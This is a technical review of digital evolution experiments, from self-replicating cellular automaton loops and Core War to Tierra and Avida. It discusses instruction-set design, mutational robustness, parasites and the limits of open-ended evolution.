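The filler changes the timing of the signals, which affects how loops collide and how tightly they pack. The researchers ran all 15 size-4 genomes against each other in pairs for 100,000 steps and found clear differences in how well they survived. Genomes that formed denser colonies tended to survive better. The correlation was 0.67 when the researchers measured colony growth over the first 2,000 steps, but only 0.27 to 0.42 over the other periods they tried. In a run that began with a size-8 ancestor, selection continued after size stopped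 changing, as several size-4 genomes dominated in turn and both density and survival rose.

They also found that collisions never break up a certain stretch of genome: a G, any number of Cs, a T, more Cs, and then TG. A lineage therefore keeps the version it starts with. By inserting a very long version, they kept all viable descendants at size 15 or larger. A size-15 loop is only slightly faster than a size-16 loop, whereas a size-4 loop is much faster than a size-5 loop. With weaker selection for small size, the dominant genome kept changing for over six million steps, until the population happened to die out. The run produced 7,106 kinds of loop, of which 58 could replicate themselves exactly.

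This is the best evidence that loop evolution need not stop quickly, but it shows change more than improvement. The experimenters had prevented the loops from evolving to smaller sizes. The populations of the main genomes were at most about 60, so chance differences in position could explain some of the turnover. The main trend was toward larger loops with more filler beside the protected stretch, and even that partly reversed.

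### Gene exchange between loops

In *Sexyloop* (Oros and Nehaniv, 2007), a tenth state lets one loop pass genes to another. When the arm of one loop hits the side of another, it can bond there and replace part of the other's genome with its own signals. In the first version, the transfer cannot begin until the start of the recipient's genome reaches the junction, but in the second it can begin almost at once.

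Oros and Nehaniv ran the evoloop and both versions of the Sexyloop on ten grids, from 100 × 100 to 1,000 × 1,000 cells. Each of the 30 runs began with a size-13 ancestor and lasted 50,000 steps. In the evoloop and the first version of the Sexyloop, size-4 loops ended up dominant, as before. In the second version, size-5 loops did, even though size-4 loops reproduced faster when the researchers timed them separately. In runs twice as long, size 5 persisted on every grid and stayed dominant on all but two. Oros and Nehaniv suspected that the size-5 loops were better adapted to exchanging genes, but they could not tell why from comparing the genomes. The result is suggestive, with one run per grid size, but it does show that the fastest replicator need not dominate once loops affect each other in more ways.

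### Why no new functions appeared

Sayama and Nehaniv report that nearly all these systems end up dominated by one or a few species, and that nobody knows a general way to prevent it. Changing the environment during a run may help, but perhaps not indefinitely.

Evoloops also have a limitation that longer runs would not remove, because their description has no part that codes for extra machinery. Von Neumann's argument relies on that part for growth in complexity, and Langton had hoped to introduce variation into it. An evoloop's genes can only extend an arm or turn it, and the rules of the grid fix what each gene does. Mutation can therefore change a loop's size, proportions and timing, and selection does act on these differences, but no sequence of Gs, Ts and Cs gives a loop a new kind of ability. When loops did gain abilities, such as gene exchange or defence against collisions, researchers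 had written them into the rules. Other researchers added enough circuitry to a loop for it to perform any computation, but the computing played no part in reproduction, so selection would not preserve or improve it.

Recent work has moved to continuous cellular automata, in which cells hold graded values instead of one of a few states. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) describes a system that conserves the total mass on the grid and lets patterns carry parameters of their own update rules. Parts of the update rule, which the loop designers had fixed for the whole grid, can then vary between patterns and evolve. Unlike the loops, such systems don't spell out a genome as a sequence of instructions. Sayama and Nehaniv say it is not yet clear which approach gives evolution more room to create new forms.

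## Machine languages that survive mutation: from Core War to Avida

Machine code, the basic instructions that a processor executes, can express any computation, unlike the genes of a self-replicating loop. But most random changes to a self-copying program in ordinary machine code break it. Such programs began to evolve only after researchers redesigned the language to tolerate errors.

A small self-replicator needs nearly every instruction it has, and an instruction drawn at random is rarely a good substitute. Schulte and his colleagues found that more than a third of random edits left ordinary software passing its tests, but those programs were much larger, and the edits only removed or reused existing code.

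### Core War

A. K. Dewdney introduced the game Core War in his Scientific American column in May 1984. Two players each write a program in Redcode, a simple machine language, and load both into a memory of 8,000 addresses. A later column, *Computer Recreations*, explains that the memory is circular, with the last address next to the first, and that a simulator called MARS executes one instruction from each program in turn. A program loses when it reaches an instruction it cannot execute, so players design their programs to overwrite each other's code. Recently, language models have also written such programs.

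Redcode addresses are relative, so address 0 is the instruction that is running and address 1 is the cell after it. According to *The beginners' guide to Redcode*, the simplest program is the Imp, which is the single instruction MOV 0, 1. MOV copies the contents of the first address into the second, so the Imp copies itself into the next cell. Execution then moves to that cell and runs the copy.

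| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Runs next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | MOV 0, 1 | empty | empty | empty | Cell 0 |
| After step 1 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | empty | empty | Cell 1 |
| After step 2 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | empty | Cell 2 |
| After step 3 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | MOV 0, 1 | Cell 3 |

The Imp is a very fragile self-replicator. Its second number could take thousands of values, but only the value 1 works. If a mutation turns the instruction into MOV 0, 2, the copy lands two cells ahead while execution moves only one cell ahead, into a cell that the Imp has not filled. In an empty memory, the program stops there.

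### Coreworld

Core War programs copied themselves perfectly, so they could not evolve. In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) made the copying unreliable. Their system, which later researchers call Coreworld, had 3,584 addresses and up to 220 execution pointers, each marking an instruction due to run. Whenever a MOV copied an instruction, it had a small chance of writing a random one of Redcode's ten instructions instead, with random numbers attached. The simulator also added new pointers at random.

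Running an instruction used up computing resources in the surrounding cells. Each cell regained enough for half an instruction per time step in "jungle" settings and a tenth of an instruction in "desert" settings. Some runs started from random instructions alone, and others also contained MICE, an eight-instruction self-replicator that had won the first Core War tournament, as Dewdney reported in *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*.

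MICE did not last, because a change to any of its instructions or a stray pointer stopped it from replicating. Fragments that copied a single instruction over and over survived, and much of the outcome depended on which instruction they copied. One run ended with 2,859 copies of CMP, which compares two values. Another filled up with 1,323 copies of ADD, and only 78 pointers were still active. In a third, which had started without MICE, 212 of the 220 pointers got stuck on instructions that jumped to themselves. The deserts produced only stuck pointers and loops.

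Little usually changed in a run after MOV instructions had almost disappeared, because MOV did the copying and was also the main source of mutations.

The most durable structures were mixtures of MOV and SPL, an instruction that splits one pointer into two. After about 100,000 time steps, one jungle contained two huge structures of this kind, with more than 800 copies of each instruction. MOV mostly copied other MOVs and SPLs, while SPL kept supplying them with pointers, so a random change did little damage. But the mixture spread without preserving any particular sequence, so it had nothing like a genome and there was little for selection to refine.

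Rasmussen and colleagues did not claim open-ended evolution, since even their best runs got stuck after three transitions. They blamed the brittleness of the language. Every mutation produced a legal instruction, but a legal instruction in the wrong place usually did something completely different from the one it replaced. They also thought that ten kinds of instruction were too few, because once a stable mixture had formed, hardly any other instruction could join it without breaking it.

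### Instructions without numbers

Thomas Ray thought that Redcode had far too many instructions. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that an instruction's operands, the numbers attached to it, count as part of the instruction under mutation. Most Redcode instructions have one or two operands, and each operand combines one of four addressing modes with a whole number. Counted this way, Redcode has about 10¹¹ different instructions. An instruction and its operands have to suit each other, and independent random changes seldom produce a combination that makes sense.

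Ray's system, Tierra, has 32 instructions, a number he chose to be of the same order as the 64 three-letter words of the genetic code. Each instruction is five bits long, and all 32 combinations of five bits are used, so flipping any bit gives another valid instruction. The instructions have no numerical operands, so a program that needs a number has to build it in a register, a small store inside the processor. To make 4, for example, it can start from 0, flip the lowest bit to get 1, and shift the bits left twice.

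### Templates instead of addresses

Without numeric addresses, a program needs another way to specify where a jump should go. Ray borrowed the idea from molecules, which find each other by matching shapes, without coordinates. Tierra has two instructions that do nothing when executed, NOP-0 and NOP-1. A short run of them after a jump forms a template, and the system searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, in which every 0 and 1 is swapped. Execution continues after that pattern. If there is no match within a set distance, the jump has no effect and execution continues.

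Suppose a loop copies an instruction, advances to the next one and jumps back. An error then inserts an extra instruction after the copying step.

| | Jump by number | Jump by template |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Cell 10 copies, cell 11 advances, and cell 12 jumps back 2, to cell 10 | The same loop, with the pattern 1110 just before cell 10 and the template 0001 after the jump |
| After the insertion | The jump is now in cell 13 and still goes back 2, to cell 11, so the loop never copies again | The jump is in cell 13, finds 1110 and returns to cell 10 |

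The extra instruction may still do harm, but the jump still works. Mutations can also hit the templates themselves. In Ray's first self-replicator, 48 of the 80 instructions belonged to templates. Of the five possible bit flips in a template instruction, four turn it into some other instruction, and the fifth changes the pattern and may send the jump to the wrong place.

### Private memory

Coreworld programs could overwrite one another. In Tierra, only the program that owns a block of memory can write to it, but others can read and execute the code there, which is how parasites later arose. Avida gives each program its own place on a grid, where by default its neighbours cannot access its code.

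Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002), in *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, showed that private memory can keep a population of programs alive, but that the language they are written in can still prevent them from improving. Without private memory, a single broken program can damage hundreds of others before it dies, and eventually the whole population goes extinct. When they ran a version of Redcode inside Avida, where programs were safe from each other, the populations survived. But more than 99.7% of the mutations in executed code were harmful, and nearly all the others were neutral. In 100 trials of at least 2,000 generations each, no beneficial mutation appeared after the first 70 generations.

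### Avida's optional modifiers

Avida has three do-nothing instructions, nop-A, nop-B and nop-C. They form templates as in Tierra, but match cyclically, with A matching B, B matching C, and C matching A. They also modify the instruction before them. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (Bryson and Ofria, 2013) explains that the instruction *inc* adds one to register BX, or to AX if nop-A follows it. A modifier therefore acts partly like an operand, but it is optional. If a mutation removes it, *inc* still works and only the register changes.

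Some later languages brought operands back. *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution* uses a language in which each instruction takes three arguments and any sequence of instructions is valid. Whether a language has operands may therefore matter less than how much a typical change to one alters what the program does.

### Testing five instruction sets

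Ofria and colleagues also compared five versions of Avida's language. For each, they ran 100 populations of 3,600 programs, which could earn extra processor time by performing logical operations. Besides copying errors, each program had a 5% chance per reproduction of gaining or losing one instruction.

| Version | Instructions | What was different | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28 | Complementary templates | Many populations soon got stuck at a fixed length |
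| Direct matching | 28 | A template matches an identical pattern | Fewer got stuck early |
| No templates | 27 | Jumps use a number in a register | Poor adaptation and few changes in length |
| Memory size | 29 | One extra instruction reports the program's length | A fast start |
| Long | 84 | Many variants of the standard instructions | Fitness lagged behind |

Genome length mattered because programs needed room for new code. To reproduce, a program must calculate how much memory its offspring will need. The original ancestor did this by finding the template at its own end, so it counted any inserted instruction. In many standard populations, a mutation made the search stop at the copying loop instead, and the program doubled that distance to get its full length. This took fewer instructions, so selection favoured it, but the calculated length no longer changed when the genome did. Just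 under 45% of the standard populations developed this problem within the first 2,000 time units, compared with 3% of those that used direct matching. When the researchers excluded these early cases, the two versions had statistically equivalent fitness.

Complementary matching, which Ray had taken from biology, was therefore no advantage here. Templates themselves did seem to help, but that comparison was less well controlled, because the version without them also lacked other instructions and needed a different ancestor. The poor result for the 84-instruction version supports Ray's preference for a small set. Ofria and colleagues suggested that a random change is less likely to be an improvement when there are more instructions, but beneficial mutations were too rare in every version for them to check this directly.

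### Twenty-five designs in seven environments

Bryson and Ofria tested 25 designs in seven environments, with 200 populations for each combination. Seventeen of the designs, which added registers, labels or ways of searching the genome, had no consistent effect. Going from 3 registers to 16 made the instruction set 50% larger and did little harm, so extra instructions seem to do serious harm only when there are very many of them. But Bryson and Ofria had picked changes they expected to help, so their results are little help in estimating how much damage a bad design would do.

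Two changes helped in most environments. The first let several modifiers act on one instruction, so a program could choose each register separately. This raised the share of tasks performed in the median population from 18% to 51% in an environment that rewarded 77 logical operations. The second split a combined input-and-output instruction in two, which raised the share from 56% to 68% in a later comparison.

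The table compares Avida's default language with one that combined features from all six groups of changes. It shows the share of available tasks that the average program in the median population performed.

| Environment | Default | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 9 logical operations | 83% | 95% |
| The same 9, with limited resources | 91% | 94% |
| 77 logical operations | 19% | 55% |
| Fibonacci sequence | 20% | 46% |
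| Producing 12 specified numbers | 15% | 15% |
| Following a marked path | under 1% | about 1% |
| Sorting 10 numbers | under 1% | 0% |

Leaving numbers out of the language protects programs from bad operands but makes it hard for them to produce specified numbers. Bryson and Ofria suggested adding an instruction for producing them.

The fall to zero in sorting is probably an artefact. Programs that repeated their input sometimes earned a reward by luck, and after the split, repeating the input took two instructions instead of one. But evolution didn't come close to solving the task in the time allowed under any of the designs, even though a person had written an Avida program that sorts correctly in the default language.

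### Mutational robustness

How often mutations do harm depends on both the language and the program written in it. Mutational robustness is the share of single mutations that leave a genome no worse off. A genome of length *ℓ* in a language of *D* instructions has (*D* − 1)*ℓ* mutants that differ by one replaced instruction, so a 100-instruction genome in the 28-instruction language has 2,700. Ofria and his colleagues tested every such mutant of the programs that came to dominate their populations. Their handwritten ancestor had a robustness of only 0.005, and evolution raised it considerably. Part of the increase came from code that did nothing, where mutations cannot hurt.

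*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) explains why selection favours robust genomes. Suppose two strains copy themselves equally fast and half of all offspring carry a mutation. One in ten mutations is neutral in strain A and one in five is neutral in strain B, and the rest are lethal. Then 55% of A's offspring and 60% of B's survive, so B grows about 10% faster. If nearly every offspring has a mutation, B grows about twice as fast, and it would win even if A copied itself 1.5 times as quickly.

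A strain grows at the rate *σQ*, where *σ* is its copying speed and *Q* is the fraction of its offspring that are viable. Wilke and Adami assume that *Q* = e^(−*αμ*), where *μ* is the mutation rate and *α* is larger for more fragile strains. In their example, strain A copies 10% faster than strain B but has *α* = 0.4, while B has *α* = 0.2. The two grow equally fast when 1.1 × e^(−0.4*μ*) = e^(−0.2*μ*), which gives *μ* = ln(1.1)/0.2, or about 0.48. Above that mutation rate, B grows faster than A even though it copies more slowly.

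Robustness can also increase within a strain, because neutral mutations change which further mutations are neutral. Genomes of equal fitness form a network, with a link between any two that differ by one mutation. Suppose three such genomes are linked in a row and all other mutations are lethal. The middle genome has two neutral neighbours instead of one, so it loses fewer offspring and receives mutants from both sides. The population settles into the proportions given by the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. These proportions are 1 : √2 : 1, so the middle genome makes up 41% of the population, even though all three copy themselves at the same speed. In larger networks too, the population moves towards the regions where neutral neighbours are most common.

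### Survival of the flattest

In 2001 Claus Wilke, Christoph Adami and three colleagues tested whether digital organisms that were robust to mutation could outcompete ones that copied themselves faster. They started two populations from each of 40 ancestors, in environments that were identical except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, the organisms that had evolved at the lower rate tended to copy themselves faster. The researchers chose the 12 pairs in which the difference in speed was at least 50% and made the two strains in each pair compete at a range of mutation rates.

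In all 12 pairs, the fast strain won at low mutation rates and the slow strain won at high ones. In two pairs, the fast strain lost at high rates even though it could copy itself more than ten times as fast as the slow strain when there were no mutations. In the one example that Wilke and Adami plot, the slow strain started winning at about 1.25 mutations per genome.

On a fitness landscape, the fast strain sits on a high, narrow peak and the slow one on a lower, flatter peak. At high mutation rates, most offspring of the fast strain fall far down the slope, while those of the slow strain stay near the top. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest". Wilke said in Caltech's announcement that organisms can "trade replication speed for robustness against mutations". Digital organisms became more robust even when the experimenters held genome length fixed, so they did not need extra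 unused code. Wilke and Adami admitted that they did not understand how the genomes became more robust.

Robustness protects what a lineage already has but does not guarantee that any of its mutants will be better. Ofria and his colleagues argued that robustness and evolvability tend to go together, but their results fit this only loosely. Programs in the version with the length-reporting instruction discarded unused code and ended up less robust, yet that version adapted fastest at first.

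### Who improves the language

People made all the improvements to these languages. A mutation in Avida can rearrange existing instructions, but it cannot add a new kind or let an instruction take a second modifier. Bryson and Ofria had to write that change into the virtual processor themselves, and they decided to keep it after comparing hundreds of populations. Selection cannot act on the processor because it is not part of any organism. Later work with a language called Push moved one part of the fixed machinery, the code that produces mutations, into the programs themselves.

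## Tierra: parasites and the shrinking of replicators

Thomas Ray, a tropical ecologist, wanted to watch evolution happen faster than it does in a rainforest. The artificial life group at Los Alamos doubted his plan could work because they thought computer languages were too brittle, according to the magazine Grow by Ginkgo (2021). Ray started Tierra on 3 January 1990 with a single program and left it running overnight. He expected to spend years refining it, but parasites had evolved by morning. In its standard form, Tierra rewards programs only for making copies, so its history is a good test of what selection for copying alone can do.

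### Time, death and mutation

Tierra's memory, which Ray called the soup, holds about 60,000 instructions. Every program has its own virtual processor, and the real computer runs these processors in turn, each for a short slice of time. A newborn program joins the circular queue just ahead of its parent, so it waits a full round for its first slice. The experimenter decides whether all slices are equal or depend on the program's length.

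A second queue, the reaper, keeps the memory from filling up. As Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, new programs enter at the bottom, and once the memory is about 80% full, the reaper kills the program at the top. A program generally moves up one place when it causes an error and down one place when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions. Faulty programs therefore die early, but the risk of death rises with age for good programs too.

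Ray built three kinds of error into Tierra. A random bit in memory flips about once for every 10,000 instructions executed. Copying flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about 3% to 8% of the offspring of an 80-instruction program contain a copying error. Instructions also sometimes give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one, which can spoil a copy without changing the parent.

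Ray found that once parasites had evolved, evolution could continue without any of the three, because parasites copy unreliably and mix pieces of code from different programs. He did not work out exactly how the mixing happens.

### The ancestor's life cycle

Ray wrote the 80-instruction ancestor to debug the simulator, and all it does is copy itself. It locates positions in memory by matching templates instead of using numbered addresses.

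1. It searches backwards for the pattern 1111, which marks its beginning, and stores the address.
2. It searches forwards for 1110, which marks its end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
3. It requests a block of memory of that length for its offspring.
4. It calls its copying procedure, marked 1100. This procedure copies one instruction, lowers a counter, stops if the counter has reached zero, and otherwise moves to the next instruction and repeats. Each repetition takes 10 steps.
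5. It executes DIVIDE, which gives the offspring a processor and a place in both queues. The parent can no longer write to the offspring's memory.
6. It returns to step 3 without measuring itself again.

The first replication takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813. After about 400,000 steps, the memory contains about 375 programs and their unfinished offspring, and the reaper starts removing programs.

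### From parasites to cheaters

A single flipped bit can turn the copying marker, 1100, into the end marker, 1110. A program with this mutation calculates its length as 45, so its offspring receives only the first 45 instructions and has no copying procedure. The offspring is a parasite that cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra protects a program's memory only against writing, so the parasite's search for a copying procedure can find one in a neighbour a few hundred instructions away. The parasite's processor then runs the neighbour's code, which copies the parasite instead of the neighbour because the processor's registers still hold the parasite's address and length.

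The parasite does not harm its host directly but competes with it for space, and it replicates almost twice as fast, as Ray noted in *parasites* (1996). It cannot replace its hosts completely, because when hosts become rare, more of the parasites' calls fail, and each failure moves a parasite closer to death. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predator and prey populations do.

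Ray went on to find several further stages. The table gives the length of one example of each, and how often he reported it.

| Stage | Length | What happens | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite | 45 | It runs a neighbour's copying code | Typically, within the first few million steps of a run |
| Resistant host | 79 | Parasites reproduce a little beside it and then die out | In some runs |
| Parasite that overcomes resistance | 51 | It coexists with resistant hosts | Occasionally |
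| Hyperparasite | 80 | It captures the processors of parasites | Sometimes |
| Cooperator | 61 | It reproduces only next to similar programs | No frequency given |
| Cheater | 27 | It captures processors as they pass between cooperators | No frequency given |

Ray tested 15 parasites of length 51 against a resistant host, and only one could persist. Ray (1994) added in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* that parasites could get around resistance by remeasuring themselves before each replication.

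A hyperparasite lets a parasite use its code for one replication. The copying procedure then jumps to the hyperparasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the parasite. The loop measures the hyperparasite and stores the result in the parasite's processor, which makes copies of the hyperparasite from then on. In *hyper-parasites* (1996), Ray compared this to parallel computing, because the hyperparasite can produce two offspring at once, one with its own processor and one with the parasite's.

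Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct, which left communities of closely related programs. Some of these programs then became cooperators, which could not reproduce alone. To return to its own beginning, a cooperator jumps to a pattern found at the end of a genome. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands at the end of that neighbour, and execution continues into the cooperator. Ray thought this arrangement spread because it allowed shorter templates, and so shorter programs. A cheater sits between two cooperators, takes control of the processor as it passes, and substitutes its own address and length.

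Only the parasites seem to have evolved regularly. The whole sequence took about a billion steps, and Ray did not report how many runs completed it. He described some other developments as occurring in a single run, such as programs that measured half their length and doubled the result. This method later evolved in many Avida populations.

Even so, the sequence is good evidence for Ray's view that self-copying programs can evolve ways to succeed that nobody planned. Parasites may also help preserve variety. In one experiment without mutation, Ray started with hosts of 20 different lengths, and only the eight shortest remained after 30 million steps. When he repeated it with one kind of parasite added, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. But every stage of the sequence depended on Ray's decision to let programs execute each other's code, and every new ability was a way of getting copied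 or preventing another program from being copied.

### Why the replicators shrank

Suppose a program has length *L* and needs *k* steps to copy each instruction, so that one replication takes *kL* steps. If the system gives each program time in proportion to *L^a*, its replication rate is proportional to

*L^a* / (*kL*) = *L*^(*a* − 1) / *k*

Ray called *a* the slicer power. When *a* = 0, every program gets equal time and the rate is proportional to 1/*L*. When *a* = 1, time is proportional to length, so length cancels out of the rate. The table compares three programs with the same *k*, assuming that the 45-instruction parasite always has a host nearby.

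| Length | Relative rate, *a* = 0 | Relative rate, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 45 | 80/45 = 1.78 | 1 |
| 22 | 80/22 = 3.64 | 1 |

Small differences in length had little effect in Ray's competitions. Programs of length 79 had an expected advantage of only 1.3% over programs of length 80, and the two coexisted. Their expected advantage over programs of length 93 was 18%, and they drove those programs extinct in about six million steps.

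With equal time and frequent mutation, independent replicators shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22 overnight, in a little over 1,500 generations. The smallest needed 146 steps for its first replication, compared with the ancestor's 839, which made it 5.75 times as efficient. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of 3.64, and taking fewer steps per instruction copied (a lower *k*) accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.58. The lower *k* would be an advantage even if *a* were 1, because it helps at any length.

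The 22-instruction program uses templates of one symbol instead of four and has no separate copying procedure. It executes DIVIDE near the beginning, but this fails on the first pass because there is no offspring yet. After copying itself, the program returns to the beginning, where DIVIDE now releases the finished offspring.

Replicators stopped shrinking at different lengths in different runs. Some runs never got below 27 or 30 instructions however long they continued, even though 22 was possible. They were stuck on local peaks in the fitness landscape. Replicators shrank fastest when a copying mutation affected one program in four per generation, while higher mutation rates sometimes destroyed the whole community.

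### Spiegelman's RNA

Virus RNA had shrunk in the same way in Spiegelman's test-tube experiment in 1967. Molecules that made more copies between transfers made up more of the next sample, much as programs that replicate faster between deaths come to make up more of Tierra's population. The RNA lost 95% of its length, compared with 72.5% for Tierra's smallest replicator.

If copying time depended only on length, the final RNA would replicate about 19 times as fast as the original. The real advantage was probably smaller, because the enzyme also needs time to attach and start copying.

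The RNA could lose more because it did not have to copy itself. It only had to keep the sequence that the enzyme recognises, whereas an independent program in Tierra has to keep the instructions for measuring and copying itself. In this respect the RNA was more like a parasite, relying on the enzyme as a parasite relies on its host's copying procedure. Sayama's evoloops later shrank for much the same reason as the RNA and the Tierra programs.

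### Giving longer programs more time

Setting *a* = 1 removes the penalty for length, but it doesn't favor programs that use the extra length well. Even a useless instruction adds just enough processor time to copy that instruction.

Ray's longest runs with this setting lasted up to 2.86 billion steps. Genomes stayed at 80-odd instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. After that, the communities alternated between long stable periods and bursts of change, but the typical length stayed in or near this range. When Ray favoured long programs by setting *a* above 1, genomes usually grew to several hundred instructions and stopped, though in one run they exceeded 23,000.

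Long genomes are also harder to copy accurately. At Ray's usual error rates, a genome of 1,000 instructions would average 0.4 to 1 copying errors per replication. Ray saw two communities die out soon after their typical genome length rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. He had not lowered the mutation rate as the genomes grew, and he suspected that the organisms could no longer reproduce reliably.

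Programs could also exploit the way the system measured length. In a run of 15 billion steps, one evolved program had 36 instructions but requested 72 cells of memory for its offspring. Tierra based processor time on the size of this block, not the code inside it, so the program received twice as much time as it should have.

The same program contained a real improvement. Its copying loop was unrolled, meaning that it copied three instructions per repetition and so checked the counter and jumped back less often. Copying each instruction took six steps instead of ten, and one of the six was needed only because of the doubled memory request. This is Ray's best example of evolution producing a more complex algorithm, though the new algorithm still only copied. Unrolled loops evolved more than once, since Ray later reported versions that copied two instructions per repetition as well as versions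 that copied three.

### Giving programs time for useful functions

The other remedy is to give programs extra processor time for doing something besides copying themselves. Suppose a function adds *f* instructions to a program of length *L*, and all programs otherwise get equal time. The function speeds up replication only if it multiplies the program's time by more than (*L* + *f*)/*L*. To offset a 20-instruction function, an 80-instruction program needs more than 25% extra time, and a 22-instruction program needs about 91%. Shrinking therefore makes it harder to add functions later, unless the reward is large.

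Ray proposed inserting pieces of ordinary software into the programs' genomes and giving each program processor time according to how well that software worked, which he recognised would be artificial selection. The drawback is that a person has to decide which functions to reward and by how much, so evolution no longer depends on self-copying alone. Avida took this approach, but Ray's next projects mostly kept reproduction as the only reward and changed what reproduction required.

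### Programs with several processors

In the first of these projects, a new instruction called *split* gave a program a second processor that could work on the same copy. Ray and Kurt Thearling compared this to the evolution of multicellular life, with each processor as a cell. Their ancestor program used two processors, each copying part of the genome, and they wanted to see whether evolution would add more.

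*Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life* (Thearling and Ray, 1994) explains that the original instructions made it awkward for processors to divide up the work. The researchers added four instructions that made this easier, including two that calculated where each processor should start copying. Programs with four processors then evolved and replicated about 30% faster. They also grew from 44 instructions to 52, of which 15 did nothing except make the length a multiple of four so that the work divided evenly. Later generations lost much of this padding, and the length fell to 40.

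In one early result, a flaw in Tierra made programs appear to copy themselves in two steps. The simulator let a program save unused time whenever it added processors. A program that created eight at once gave each processor enough time in a single turn to finish copying an offspring, which the next processor then released. Thearling and Ray had to change the simulator twice because their first correction penalized additional processors too heavily.

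*Evolving Parallel Computation* (Thearling and Ray, 1997) reports over 60 further runs, in which programs generally shrank first and then added processors. They reached 16 processors in some runs, where that was the limit, and 32 when the limit was higher. At 32, adding processors no longer helped, because a 70-instruction program with 32 processors took almost exactly as long to replicate as a 60-instruction program with 16. A longer genome could therefore outcompete a shorter one when it made copying faster. Thearling and Ray had hoped for cells that specialised in different tasks, but all the processors still did the same job on different parts of the genome.

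### Network Tierra

Ray thought that Tierra's environment was too simple to favour specialised cells. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995), he wrote that a "primary obstacle" to complexity was that no elaborate program could beat a copying algorithm of 20 to 60 bytes. He wanted to run Tierra on the spare processor time of thousands of internet-connected computers. Programs might then have to sense which computers were idle and move to them, perhaps following the night around the world.

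Ray hoped to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution that produced many kinds of complex animals more than 500 million years ago. People would then search the network for useful programs and domesticate them, as their ancestors had done with wild plants and animals.

The tests in Ray's *Network Tierra* (1998) used about 150 computers. At random intervals, an "apocalypse" killed every program on one computer, so lineages that never moved could not survive. The new ancestor already had two reproductive cells, which copied the genome, and eight sensory cells, which compared conditions on different computers and selected where to send the offspring.

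At first the sensory system was faulty, and evolution eliminated it. *Non-functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) describes one resulting program, which moved between computers at random and had 256 identical reproductive cells, the maximum allowed. Its genome was 4,352 bytes long, but it executed only 125 of them. The cells shared the copying, so each had to copy only 17 bytes, and there was little pressure to remove the unexecuted code.

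*Functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) reports that after Ray fixed the faults, the sensory cells persisted indefinitely and programs evolved many different ways of choosing a destination. In several cases, a gene was duplicated, one copy ran in the reproductive cells and the other in the sensory cells, and the two gradually came to do different things. Biologists think that duplication followed by divergence was important in the evolution of complex genomes.

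Around 2000, Ray reported in *Evolution of Complexity* that the sensory cells of one lineage had split into two groups with different tasks, which raised the number of cell types from two to three. This is the clearest increase in complexity that Tierra produced, and it supports Ray's idea that a more demanding environment can preserve complex code. However, people had written the original sensory system, so the experiment did not test whether one could evolve from nothing. According to Grow by Ginkgo, the project later faltered because the programs reproduced so quickly that they used too much expensive network capacity.

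### What Tierra did not produce

In 1991 Ray described evolution in Tierra as open-ended. By about 2000 he had concluded that the original system, after a long and productive period, "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". He thought the community as a whole had arguably become more complex before then, but individual replicators generally had not. The exceptions were loop unrolling and the use of more processors, both of which made copying faster.

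The original programs also did "no useful work", in Ray's words. They never developed a function valuable apart from reproduction, and nothing in their environment would have rewarded one. The network version rewarded programs for choosing a good computer, and evolution there modified the sensory system Ray had supplied. Neither version produced the explosion of complexity he had hoped for.

Ray was unsure why. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, he suggested that the experiments had been too small and too short, but also that computers might be a poorer medium for evolution than organic chemistry. Two years later, he still had no evidence on whether digital evolution could come within a few orders of magnitude of biological evolution or would fall short by ten orders of magnitude.

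## Replicators that arise from random code

Tierra, the evoloop and most later systems started with a hand-written replicator. Without one, evolution cannot start until a program that copies itself appears by chance. How long that takes depends on how common replicators are among random programs and on whether anything makes them more likely to appear.

### Early attempts

In the 1950s, Barricelli ran experiments with numbers on a row of 512 squares in the Princeton computer. The rules copied every number, so he did not need to write a replicator, but cooperation between numbers arose spontaneously. If a number landed where another had been in the previous generation, the rules copied it a second time, at a distance set by that other number. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) repeated some of these experiments in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*.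 Groups of numbers that helped each other to multiply soon formed and spread as units. Some could repair themselves, and others were parasites. Evolution was not open-ended when the same rules applied everywhere, but it stayed active for longer when different patches had different rules.

Barricelli also had two groups play a game called TacTix when they competed for the same place, using strategies encoded in their numbers. The winner reproduced, and the groups played better over the generations.

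In the 1990s, others tried to get replication itself to arise. Koza began with simple elements that could only attach themselves to one another, and obtained programs that reproduced and improved (*Spontaneous emergence of self-replicating and evolutionarily self-improving computer programs*, 1994). Pargellis built a system called Amoeba, in which replicators arose from random instructions. *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) describes three stages in this process. Some instructions first became more common than others, then short sequences spread through memory, and finally some of those sequences combined into a replicator. The replicator therefore arose from code that was no longer a uniform random mixture.

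### How rare replicators are in Avida

Avida's designers assumed that replicators were too rare to find at random, according to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015). One handwritten ancestor is 15 instructions long, in a version of the language that has 26 different instructions. If it were the only replicator of that length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs per second would need about 50,000 years to find it.

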